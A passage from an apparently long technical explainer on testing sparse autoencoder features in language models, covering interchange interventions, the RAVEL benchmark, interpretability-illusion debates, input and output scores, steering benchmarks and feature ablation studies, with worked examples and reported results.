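4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. $Y_1$ is now False, as in the source, and $Y_2$ is False, as in the base, so $Z$ is True.
5. Compare the two outputs. The network passes if it now answers True.

The network outputs False on both inputs, so it can't pass the test by copying the source's output. It has to combine the new value of $Y_1$ with the old value of $Y_2$.

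Swaps that should not change the output are also informative. If the source starts with two squares, $Y_1$ is True in both runs, so the output has to stay False. If the four neurons also encoded *which* shape the pair consisted of, and later layers used that information, this swap could change the answer and reveal a second use of the neurons.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

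$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{output of }\mathcal{L}_i=\text{output of }\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big]$$

If the outputs agree after 930 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 0.93. If the base is also the source, the swap changes nothing and the measure is ordinary accuracy. The shapes task has only 81 inputs, so Geiger and colleagues could test their hand-built network on all 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and on all 531,441 combinations in which $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ come from different sources. The network matched the algorithm every time. For trained networks, researchers have to sample swaps and compare the result with chance, which is about 0.5 on a task with two equally common answers.

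In trained networks, a variable rarely has neurons of its own. The experimenter then translates the activation vector into new coordinates, makes the swap there and translates back. With SAE features as the coordinates, and the SAE's reconstruction error left in place, swapping feature $j$ amounts to

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}+\big(f_j(\mathbf{x}_{\text{source}})-f_j(\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

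If the feature's activation is 2 on the base input and 5 on the source input, the swap adds 3 units of its decoder direction. Unlike strong steering, the swap always sets the feature to a value it has on real text.

Geiger and colleagues treat SAEs as only approximate translations because an SAE, unlike a rotation of the coordinates, never reconstructs its input perfectly. Superposition causes another difficulty for the theory, which Englberger and Dhami illustrate with three concepts in two dimensions. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, setting all three features to 1 gives the zero vector, the same as setting them all to 0. Later layers receive the same input in both cases, so the features can't act as three fully independent variables. This matters less when concepts are sparse, because such combinations are then rare.

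### One variable with several consequences

The earlier French feature example shows why this test suits the least strict reading of the functional definition. The example's causal model is $A=F$ for French words and $B=0.4FL$ for formal wording, where $F$ means French text and $L$ means legal text.

When the base is an English legal text and the source is a casual French message, swapping the French feature changes $F$ to 1 and leaves $L$ at 1. The causal model therefore predicts that A will rise from 0 to 1 and B from 0 to 0.4. The network matches both predictions, even though B was 0 on both texts. When the base is a casual English message, the causal model predicts that the same swap will raise A to 1 and leave B at 0, and the network matches this too.

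The feature's effects are not constant, and arguably not confined, but it passes the interchange test because the model predicted every change.

The test can also reveal uses of a feature that a researcher would miss by looking at its effects on a few texts. Suppose the French feature has an activation of 1 on prose and 1.5 on verse, and a third reader uses this difference to promote rhymes. The causal model predicts that swapping the feature's activations between a French novel and a French poem will change nothing, since $F$ is 1 in both, but the swap would change the rhymes. A researcher could fix the causal model by adding a variable for verse, but would then have to accept that the feature carries two variables.

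A feature also fails the test if swapping its value does not have an effect that the causal model predicts. After absorption, for example, the city feature is off in texts about Paris, just as it is in texts about dogs. Swapping its value between the two therefore changes nothing, although the causal model predicts that the network will stop treating Paris as a city.

### Swapping Paris's country for Tokyo's

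A language model gives one answer at a time, so checking several consequences takes several prompts. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the *RAVEL* benchmark on this principle. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. For cities, these are country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To test a set of features for "country", the experimenter runs the model on a text about Tokyo and records the features' values at the last token of "Tokyo". The experimenter then gives the model prompts about Paris and inserts those values at the last token of "Paris". *AdaptiveK* (2025), which uses the benchmark to compare SAEs, describes the desired result as Paris's country changing to Japan while its language stays French. Copying Tokyo's whole activation vector wouldn't isolate country, because it should change every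 attribute at once.

| The prompt asks for Paris's | Normal answer | Ideal answer after swapping only the country | Expected answer after copying the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan |
| Language | French | French | Japanese |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Asia |

The benchmark measures the two requirements separately and averages them:

$$\text{Cause}=P(\text{the target answer becomes the source's})$$
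$$\text{Iso}=P(\text{another attribute's answer stays the base's})$$
$$\text{Disentangle}=\tfrac12(\text{Cause}+\text{Iso})$$

where Iso is an average over all the other attributes.

The last row of the table shows a problem with using RAVEL to test the single-variable reading. Huang and colleagues note that a city's country entails its continent, so a city in Japan must be in Asia. If the network stores the two separately, a clean swap of the country leaves the continent as Europe. But if the network computes the continent from the country, changing the country should change the answer to Asia. Under RAVEL, this would count against the feature, whereas under a causal model with an arrow from country to continent, it would count as correct.

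RAVEL therefore tests whether an intervention's effects are confined to the target attribute. Its implicit causal model treats the attributes as independent variables, but Huang and colleagues don't assume that every pair can be separated. They regard a failure to separate two attributes as information about how the network organises its knowledge.

### How SAE features score

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model from Meta. Their SAE had 16,384 features for 4,096-dimensional activation vectors, and they trained it on Wikipedia sentences that mentioned the benchmark's entities. For each attribute, they used a sparse linear classifier to select the features most useful for predicting it. They thus chose features based on the information in the features' activations, then tested the features' effects.

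The supervised methods had an advantage because they used swaps in training. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for a set of directions that produce the right answer for the target attribute when swapped. Its multi-task version also trains those directions to leave the other attributes unchanged. Differential binary masking uses swaps to select individual neurons. The scores below are percentages averaged over the five kinds of entity.

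| Method | What it learns from | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole vector | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | Activations, plus labels to select features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Differential binary masking | Swaps of the target attribute | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Swaps of the target attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
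| Multi-task DAS | Swaps of the target and of other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The baseline for these scores is nearly 50%, because an intervention that did nothing would never change the target but would almost always preserve the other attributes. The SAE's average is no better than that. Selecting raw neurons worked slightly better than the SAE, even though SAEs are meant to replace polysemantic neurons.

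The average also hides two opposite kinds of failure, which are visible in the results for unseen cities:

| Target attribute | SAE: changes the target | SAE: preserves the rest | Multi-task DAS: changes the target | Multi-task DAS: preserves the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70.0% | 40.4% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Language | 5.0% | 91.8% | 51.7% | 86.4% |
| Continent | 15.2% | 82.5% | 69.2% | 92.1% |

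The SAE's country features changed the country slightly more often than the supervised directions did, but they usually changed other attributes too. The SAE's language features preserved the other attributes mainly because they had hardly any effect. These features had helped the classifier predict the language, so they carried information about it but gave little control over it.

The comparison doesn't rule out that the dictionary contained more useful features, which a different selection method might have found. Multi-task DAS is trained on the quantity that the benchmark measures, whereas the SAE's training doesn't use intervention effects. In this experiment, the intervention also passes the activation vector through the SAE, whose imperfect reconstruction can change answers by itself. The score applies to the whole set of features selected for each attribute, not to single features.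 Adding features to the set generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score.

Some of the entanglement seems to come from the network itself, since none of the five supervised methods could fully separate country from language or latitude from longitude, although language and continent were separable. For the country directions that multi-task DAS found, the share of other attributes preserved rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a feature's selectivity depends partly on the SAE's layer.

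Newer SAEs score higher on RAVEL. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of 0.72 to 0.74 for a BatchTopK SAE, which caps the number of active features instead of penalising activation, when at least 160 features were active per token. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results because the SAE is a different type, and scores also depend on the language model and how researchers select features.

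In a control from the same experiments, an SAE whose encoder kept its random initial weights throughout training still scored 0.63. If doing nothing again scores about 0.5, this SAE achieved more than half of the fully trained SAE's improvement over that baseline. Training the encoder does help, but a score well above 0.5 isn't good evidence that the SAE has learned when each concept is present.

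Reducing absorption and splitting hasn't clearly helped either. *C²R* (2026) adds a training constraint that reduces both problems compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but the two SAEs had similar RAVEL scores. This is surprising if absorption causes interventions to miss part of a concept. The scores may be similar because RAVEL intervenes on sets of features, and a set can include all the fragments of a split concept. Testing one feature at a time might show a larger difference.

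### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

RAVEL measures control, but a dictionary could fall short in other ways. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* compares SAEs with supervised dictionaries, which researchers build from known attributes of a task. A supervised dictionary shows what is achievable on that task, so a poor result for the SAE can't simply mean that the task was impossible. The comparison has three parts:

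- **Approximation.** The dictionary's reconstructions should be sufficient for the task, so that the network still performs it when they replace the original activations. They should also be necessary, so that removing them disrupts the task.
- **Sparse controllability.** Changing an attribute should require edits to only a few features.
- **Causal faithfulness of descriptions.** Interventions on a feature should have the effects that its description implies.

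Only the part about descriptions tests whether a feature's label fits its function. A dictionary could approximate the layer well even if changing one attribute took dozens of edits. It could also allow precise control through features whose descriptions are wrong.

The same work identified occlusion and oversplitting as problems in SAEs trained on text from a single task. In occlusion, one concept hides another in the learned features. In oversplitting, the SAE breaks a concept into too many features. Either would make an interchange test fail for a variable the network has, because an occluded variable has no feature to swap and an oversplit one needs many features to change together.

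### Changing the output through a dormant pathway

A high interchange score can also be misleading. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), swapping part of an activation vector changes the output as if a concept had changed, but the change travels along a normally dormant pathway. The swap combines this pathway with a part of the activation vector that does not affect the output.

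A layer with three coordinates is enough to show how this works. Let $x$ be 0 if a city is in France and 1 if it is in Japan, and let

$$\mathbf{h}=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

where $y$ is the network's answer, coded in the same way. The coordinate $h_1$ encodes the country, but the output ignores it. The coordinate $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is zero on every input. In normal operation, only $h_3$ carries the country to the output.

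Now swap the component along the direction $\mathbf{u}=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. For Paris, the vector is $(0,0,0)$ and the component is 0. For Tokyo, the vector is $(1,0,1)$ and the component is $1/\sqrt2$. Giving Paris the component from Tokyo produces

$$(0,0,0)+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\mathbf{u}=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0),\qquad y=2(0.5)+0=1$$

The answer is now Japan, although $h_3$ still has its value for France. The swap takes the country from $h_1$, which the output ignores, and writes it into the dormant coordinate $h_2$. Swapping only $h_1$ would therefore have no effect, and neither would swapping only $h_2$, which is zero for both cities. But swaps along $\mathbf{u}$ succeed for every pair of cities, so $\mathbf{u}$ has an interchange accuracy of 100%.

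Testing on unseen cities wouldn't expose the problem, since the swap works for them too. A better check is to split the direction into the part that affects the output and the part that doesn't, and swap each separately. Another is to compare the vector after the swap with those the network produces naturally. Here $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ is unlike any of them, even though the swapped component came from a real input.

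The dormant coordinate also shows why successful steering is weaker evidence than a successful interchange. Raising $h_2$ to 0.5 changes the answer to Japan, yet the network does not normally use $h_2$ to identify countries. More generally, Geiger and colleagues point out that steering can act on activations that are the same for every input. It can therefore show how to control a network without showing how the network reasons.

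Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who use these methods, dispute how serious the problem is. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include intuitive and desirable explanations. They say the procedure for finding illusions can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions, but credit the examples with moving the field forward.

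The small network above supports part of this reply. The direction $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$ also includes the ignored coordinate $h_1$, but swapping along it turns the vector for Paris into exactly the vector for Tokyo, which the network processes as usual. So an ignored component alone doesn't discredit a direction. The two sides also disagree less than the word "illusion" suggests. Makelov and colleagues don't reject such swaps in general, and they discuss what further evidence would justify trusting one.

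The risk is probably greater for methods that search for directions by their effects. DAS selects for any direction whose swap gives the right answer, so in the example it would not favor $(1,0,1)$ over $\mathbf{u}$. An SAE trained on the same vectors would learn $(1,0,1)$, because $\mathbf{u}$ can't reconstruct them. Dormant pathways could therefore explain some of the supervised methods' lead on RAVEL, but the benchmark scores alone can't show whether they do.

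### When the translation is too flexible

The test may also fail to distinguish one account of the network from another if researchers can use any translation between the network and the causal model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that in that case, under certain assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

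The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs and that suitable activations in each layer could produce any output. The network also needs enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions realistic for language models but acknowledge that some can fail.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the translation can supply the variable's value even if the network never computes it. The translation can identify the input from the activation vector, look up the value the algorithm gives the variable for that input and, after a swap, produce activations that make the later layers give the required answer.

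Their experiments show that training can find such translations. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested it on models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Only the two largest had learned the task. But with a flexible nonlinear translation, interchange accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task.

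Flexible translations also removed an apparent difference between layers. In a small network trained on a version of the shapes task, linear translations matched the algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which suggested that the variables were easier to find early in the network. Nonlinear translations matched the algorithm almost perfectly in every layer.

Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees only that a suitable translation exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The flexible translations did generalise to ordinary test examples, but accuracy was low when the sentence task used names that hadn't occurred in training. This suggests that researchers should test on inputs that differ substantially from the training data.

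Restricting the translation to linear functions also avoids the theorem. On the sentence task, the accuracy of linear translations largely followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress in learning the task, as one would hope if they revealed something about the model. But Sutter and colleagues could not justify this intuition formally, and the linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too. They advise using linear translations when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant variables linearly.

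That advice conflicts with an aim of Geiger and colleagues, who didn't want their theory to assume linearity. They propose treating any division of a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. But if the translation is flexible enough to make every algorithm fit, no interchange experiment can refute the hypothesis.

SAEs are less prone to this problem than a translation trained on swaps, because their decoder is linear, their encoder is linear apart from the threshold, and researchers train both before choosing a causal model to test. But researchers still select features afterwards, and with 16,384 to choose from, a search could find a set that fits by chance. The selected set should therefore also pass the test on new entities and prompts, and outperform sets selected in the same way from an SAE with random weights.

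## Whether features that detect a concept also promote it

An interchange test needs a causal model and suitable pairs of inputs, so running it on thousands of features takes a lot of work. An easier check is to compare the tokens that activate a feature with the tokens it promotes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, did this in two language models and found that the two sets of tokens matched for few features.

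### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues base both scores on the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the end of the network. They find this list, $\ell$, by normalizing the decoder direction and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, a shortcut known as the logit lens. This calculation resembles the logit weights that Bricken and colleagues used, but in a deep model it skips all the layers between the feature and the output.

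The input score is based on 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature. It is the share of these sentences in which the token with the highest activation is in $\ell$. If 60 of 80 sentences meet this condition, the score is 0.75.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times that of the most active feature. They then look at the token in $\ell$ that the model ranks highest, $\ell^*$:

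$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\Big)\,p(\ell^*),\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{normal}}$$

Here $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The rank makes little difference, since in a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens even a rank of 1,000 lowers the score by only 0.4%. The output score is therefore close to the probability the steered model assigns to a single token from the list.

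Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, for a total of 6,800 features. In the first half of each network, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reverses. In the layers between, both scores are low. Most features score highly on at most one of the two measures.

Two examples show the difference. A feature from layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. At high strength, it made the model continue "She saw a" by repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature from layer 22 promotes "hair", with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a higher strength, the model repeated "hair" over and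 over.

The "primary" feature promotes "school", which often follows "primary". Its output score is very low because the score measures how much the feature promotes tokens like "primary" itself. Even the few features with high scores for both detection and output often promote a word that commonly accompanies the one they detect. One feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "missions" made it write "statement".

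### A mismatch between detection and promotion

Suppose a feature is active on every mention of cats and on nothing else, and promotes "cute" and "lovely". Its specificity and sensitivity for cats are both 1, but its input score is 0 because "cat" isn't among the tokens it promotes. Arad and colleagues' scores would classify it as an output feature and wouldn't show that it detects cats perfectly. A feature that recognizes a whole phrase can also get an input score of 0, because the score counts only one token per sentence, which in "the capital of France is" might be "is".

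A high input score doesn't rule out polysemanticity either. A neuron that was active on ten Russian and ten Korean tokens and promoted those same twenty tokens would have an input score of 1.

The result therefore shows that features seldom promote the tokens they detect, but not that they are polysemantic in either sense. A network that predicts the next token should show some mismatch, because most words don't immediately repeat.

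The high input scores in early layers also depend on Gemma-2's use of the same table of weights to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. An early decoder direction that resembles the vector for "primary" will therefore have "primary" at the top of its list, regardless of how later layers use it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) studied features in Llama-3.1-8B, which has two separate tables, and compared their encoder weights with the input table and their decoder directions with the output table. Many early features had encoder weights that matched a coherent group of tokens, but almost none had a matching decoder direction. The encoder matches had almost disappeared after the first third of the network, and by the last layer more than half of the decoder directions matched such a group. So Llama also has early detectors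 and late promoters, but Arad and colleagues' input score would probably miss the detectors.

Liu and Deng's results may also explain the low scores in middle layers. They found features that specialize in directing attention in the next layer. Removing a feature that draws attention to its token changed the attention there by a median of 9 to 37 times as much as removing a comparable feature. The network uses such features even if no list of tokens describes what they do.

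### Describing each side separately

A fairer comparison would describe what activates a feature and what it promotes independently. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had an AI agent do this for 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. To pass, the description of the inputs had to predict activation on new prompts. At least 80% of the prompts that fitted it had to activate the feature, and at least 80% of near misses had to leave it off. The description of the outputs had to cover the tokens that the feature promoted without covering those it suppressed. Both descriptions passed for 215 features, which the researchers sorted by how the two were related:

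| Relation between input and output | Share | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

By this count, 70.7% of the features promote something other than what they detect. But the boundary between the top two rows depends on how finely one divides concepts, since mortar relates to construction materials in roughly the same way that Malibu relates to tourism. Most features in the middle row could also meet the single-variable reading of the functional definition. For example, if the variable means "this text is about tourism", it would naturally make destinations more probable.

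The 7% are the bigger problem for anyone who relies on activations, since nobody would guess from texts about progress that the feature promotes British English. The true share may be higher than 7%, because the analysis left out the 35 features that the agent couldn't describe well.

A description of a feature's effect on the output may also hold at only one steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". The unsteered model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature replaced them with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Steering against a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B had a cleaner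 effect, making the model drop the disclaimer and speak as a collective "we".

### Selecting features by their effects

If a feature's activations poorly predict what it promotes, selecting features by their effects should improve steering. Arad and colleagues first tested this by counting how often tokens from $\ell$ appeared in steered text. The average count rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether steering promotes those tokens.

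AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, is more independent. It steers a model towards a concept while the model follows an instruction. A second language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. For SAEs, the concept is a feature's existing label, so the benchmark tests whether labels match effects. Arad and colleagues ran it on Gemma-2-9B:

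| SAE steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Replication without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the originally reported scores. Compared with their own replication, which used the same instructions and judge as the filtered run, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total gain was already present in the replication, before they removed any features. They suggest that the replication may have scored higher than the original because they sampled different instructions or because language models are unstable judges.

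Their comparison with supervised methods has the same weakness, since those scores come from the original AxBench paper. ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples, scored 0.630 at layer 20 and 0.401 at layer 31. The unfiltered SAE in the replication already came close to the layer 31 score. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, scored 0.602 and 0.580. In the abstract of their published version, Arad and colleagues claim to match supervised methods, which is generous for layer 20. Asking the model to include the concept scored about 1.07 for both layers.

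The filter also leaves some concepts without a feature, whereas a supervised method must be applied to all of them. Liu and colleagues accounted for this by averaging steering scores over different proportions of retained concepts. On 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, their selection method, which uses paired descriptions, did 23.2% better than no selection and 30.5% better than the output-score filter. The output-score filter therefore did slightly worse than no selection, so its benefit may not be robust.

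Better labels can also help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A feature matched a tag if the share of a post's tokens on which it was active predicted whether the post had that tag. Steering with the best 50 matches per forum came close to LoRA on several forums but remained below prompting. Removing the method's output-score filter made little difference. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised to find that features selected only for detecting a concept often promoted it too.

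This result is compatible with the mismatch that Arad and colleagues found, because the tags mostly name broad topics. A post about baseball will probably mention baseball again, so a network benefits from a feature that detects the topic and promotes its vocabulary. The word "primary" seldom follows itself, so a network would benefit less from a feature that both detects and promotes it. Also, the best 50 matches from a dictionary of 131,000 features are weak evidence about a typical feature.

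One feature's activations can correlate more strongly with the output than another's, yet adding its decoder direction can affect the output less. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that natural text can show only how the output responds to variation that occurs in that text. Adding a decoder direction may change the activation vector in a way that natural text doesn't.

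### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked a related question about whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Their interpretability score is a representational measure, because it measures how accurately a language model can predict from a feature's description which texts will activate the feature. They scored steering with AxBench's method.

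Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This correlation is the share of pairs of SAEs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which have about 50 active features per token. It was not statistically significant at any of the other five sparsity levels.

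Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

$$\Delta C=\log p_{\max}^{\text{before}}-\log p_{\max}^{\text{after}}$$

If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, $\Delta C$ is −1.1. They looked for large changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, this measure ignores *which* token the feature promotes, but it did better:

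| Selection method | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, which is the difference between the two methods' average percentage gains over no selection. Relative to the output score, the gains in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%.

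Among features selected in this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. Their analysis doesn't quite support this, because they recalculated only the steering score for the selected features. The interpretability score still describes the SAE's features in general, so the selected features could be unusually easy to interpret and the correlation could still be near zero. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best steering score, which adds noise and would weaken any correlation. Both correlations compare whole SAEs, so neither shows whether an individual feature promotes what it detects.

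### Good detectors with random decoder directions

Interpretability scores may also predict steering poorly because high scores are easy to achieve. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. Besides the frozen encoder discussed earlier, they tried a frozen decoder, where each feature adds a fixed random direction to the activation vector. They also tried a "soft-frozen" decoder, where each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

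The soft-frozen SAE had an interpretability score of 0.88, almost the same as the 0.90 of a fully trained one. But calling this baseline "random" is misleading, because training could still change its dictionary substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point, whereas two unrelated directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

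With a fully frozen decoder, the best single feature for each labelled concept detected that concept with 70% accuracy at one sparsity level, the same as in a fully trained SAE. On RAVEL, which tests control, the frozen-decoder SAE scored only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE and about 0.5 for doing nothing. Its random directions therefore lost roughly half or more of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing. A detection test can thus miss a serious defect in how features affect later layers.

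Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs can find known directions. They built artificial activation vectors from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions appearing much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of which were common ones. The researchers present these results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

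### Removing features for single words

Most of these experiments rely on strong steering. For ablation on ordinary text, the simplest features to test are those that respond to a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed such features and measured how the logit of the same word changed wherever the feature had been active. They tested every layer in seven pairings of a language model with an SAE family, 208 layers in total. In 178 of these layers, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed comparable random features.

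These features usually promote the word they detect, but often only slightly. With GemmaScope, Google's public SAEs for its Gemma models, the average drop in Gemma-2-2B was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. A drop of 0.26 lowers the odds of the word by about 23%. Features for ordinary nouns, which made up half of the sample, had an average effect of only 0.06. Early ablations disrupted the layers that followed far more than late ablations did, which fits the view that early features detect words and later layers use that information to make predictions.

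Some drop is likely in Gemma-2 because Cho and colleagues selected features whose decoder directions pointed towards one word's vector in the input table, and Gemma-2 uses the same vector to compute that word's logit. However, the drop was also significant in 31 of 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate input and output tables. For both models, "necessary" here means only that the feature contributes to the word's logit. Lowering the logit of "dog" immediately after "dog" would rarely make the model's predictions worse and could improve them.

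The effects also varied between families of SAEs. Cho and colleagues checked whether a word's rank, judged from the activation vector at the same layer, stayed within twice its previous value after the ablation. It did for 96–98% of features in LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, which suggests that other features carried the same information. For GemmaScope on the two Gemma-2 models, the figure was 62–71%.

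This contrast could come from the language models instead of the SAEs, because Cho and colleagues didn't test LlamaScope and GemmaScope on the same model. They did compare GemmaScope with another family, BatchTopK, on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Gemma-3-1B. Across 627 matched words, removing the BatchTopK feature disrupted later layers more than removing the GemmaScope feature. The two families use different activation functions, which determine which features stay on. But when Cho and colleagues changed only the activation function, in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the difference reversed. They suspect that other parts of the training recipe, such as the training text or dictionary size, are responsible. The choice of SAE may therefore partly determine how much a network appears to depend on a feature for "dog".

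## Whether a feature's effects stay on one concept and hold across contexts

A feature that promotes the concept it detects may also change unrelated concepts, or promote its concept in one text and do something else in another. The scores in the previous section would mostly miss both problems because they measure the intended effect on a single prompt or on average. Mueller and colleagues tested for changes in other concepts, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compared each feature's effects across many texts.

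### Sentences with known concepts

Counting a feature's side effects requires labels for the concepts it is not supposed to change. Mueller and colleagues therefore generated sentences from a probabilistic grammar, which builds sentences through random choices, and used those choices as labels. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other), for a total of 11 values. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

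They trained several kinds of SAE on activation vectors for these sentences from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, one of the smallest open language models. The standard ReLU SAEs and the Top-K SAEs, which keep only the 128 strongest activations, used vectors from the models' middle layers. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the activation vectors of two sentences, used the last layer.

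The researchers could also repeat sentences that were both scientific and positive, so that the two values became correlated in the SAEs' training data. An SAE trained on such data might merge the two into one feature.

### One concept per feature, many features per concept

They first examined the features' activations with the DCI scores. A classifier learns to predict each concept from all the features, and the researchers record how important each feature is for each prediction. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of feature $i$'s importance that belongs to concept $j$. The feature's disentanglement is

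$$D_i=1+\sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. A feature that matters only for tense scores 1. If it matters equally for tense and voice, it scores 0.5, and if it matters equally for all four concepts, it scores 0. Completeness is the same calculation for one concept across all the features. It is 1 if a single feature does all the work of predicting the concept, and falls as more features share it.

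Unlike the original activation vectors, every type of SAE had high disentanglement, with most features encoding at most one of the four concepts. But completeness was low, because each concept was spread over many features. With most SAE designs, adding features to a classifier helped little after about the first ten.

These scores are representational because they depend only on activations. They may also make the features look slightly more monosemantic than they are. If two features carry information about voice, the classifier can rely on the one that carries it better and give the other almost no importance for voice.

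Mueller and colleagues expected from these results that steering a feature would not change other concepts. If steering failed, they thought it would be because one feature out of ten was too weak to change its own concept.

### Side effects larger than the intended effect

For each value, such as "science", they chose the feature whose activation correlated with it most strongly and set that activation to five times its maximum in the training data. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error so the steering was the only change. They then used linear probes on the last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every value changed.

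Let $\Delta_i(z_j)$ be the change in the log-odds of value $z_j$ when the feature for value $z_i$ is steered. The feature's steering selectivity is

$$S_i=\frac{|\Delta_i(z_i)|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_i(z_j)|}$$

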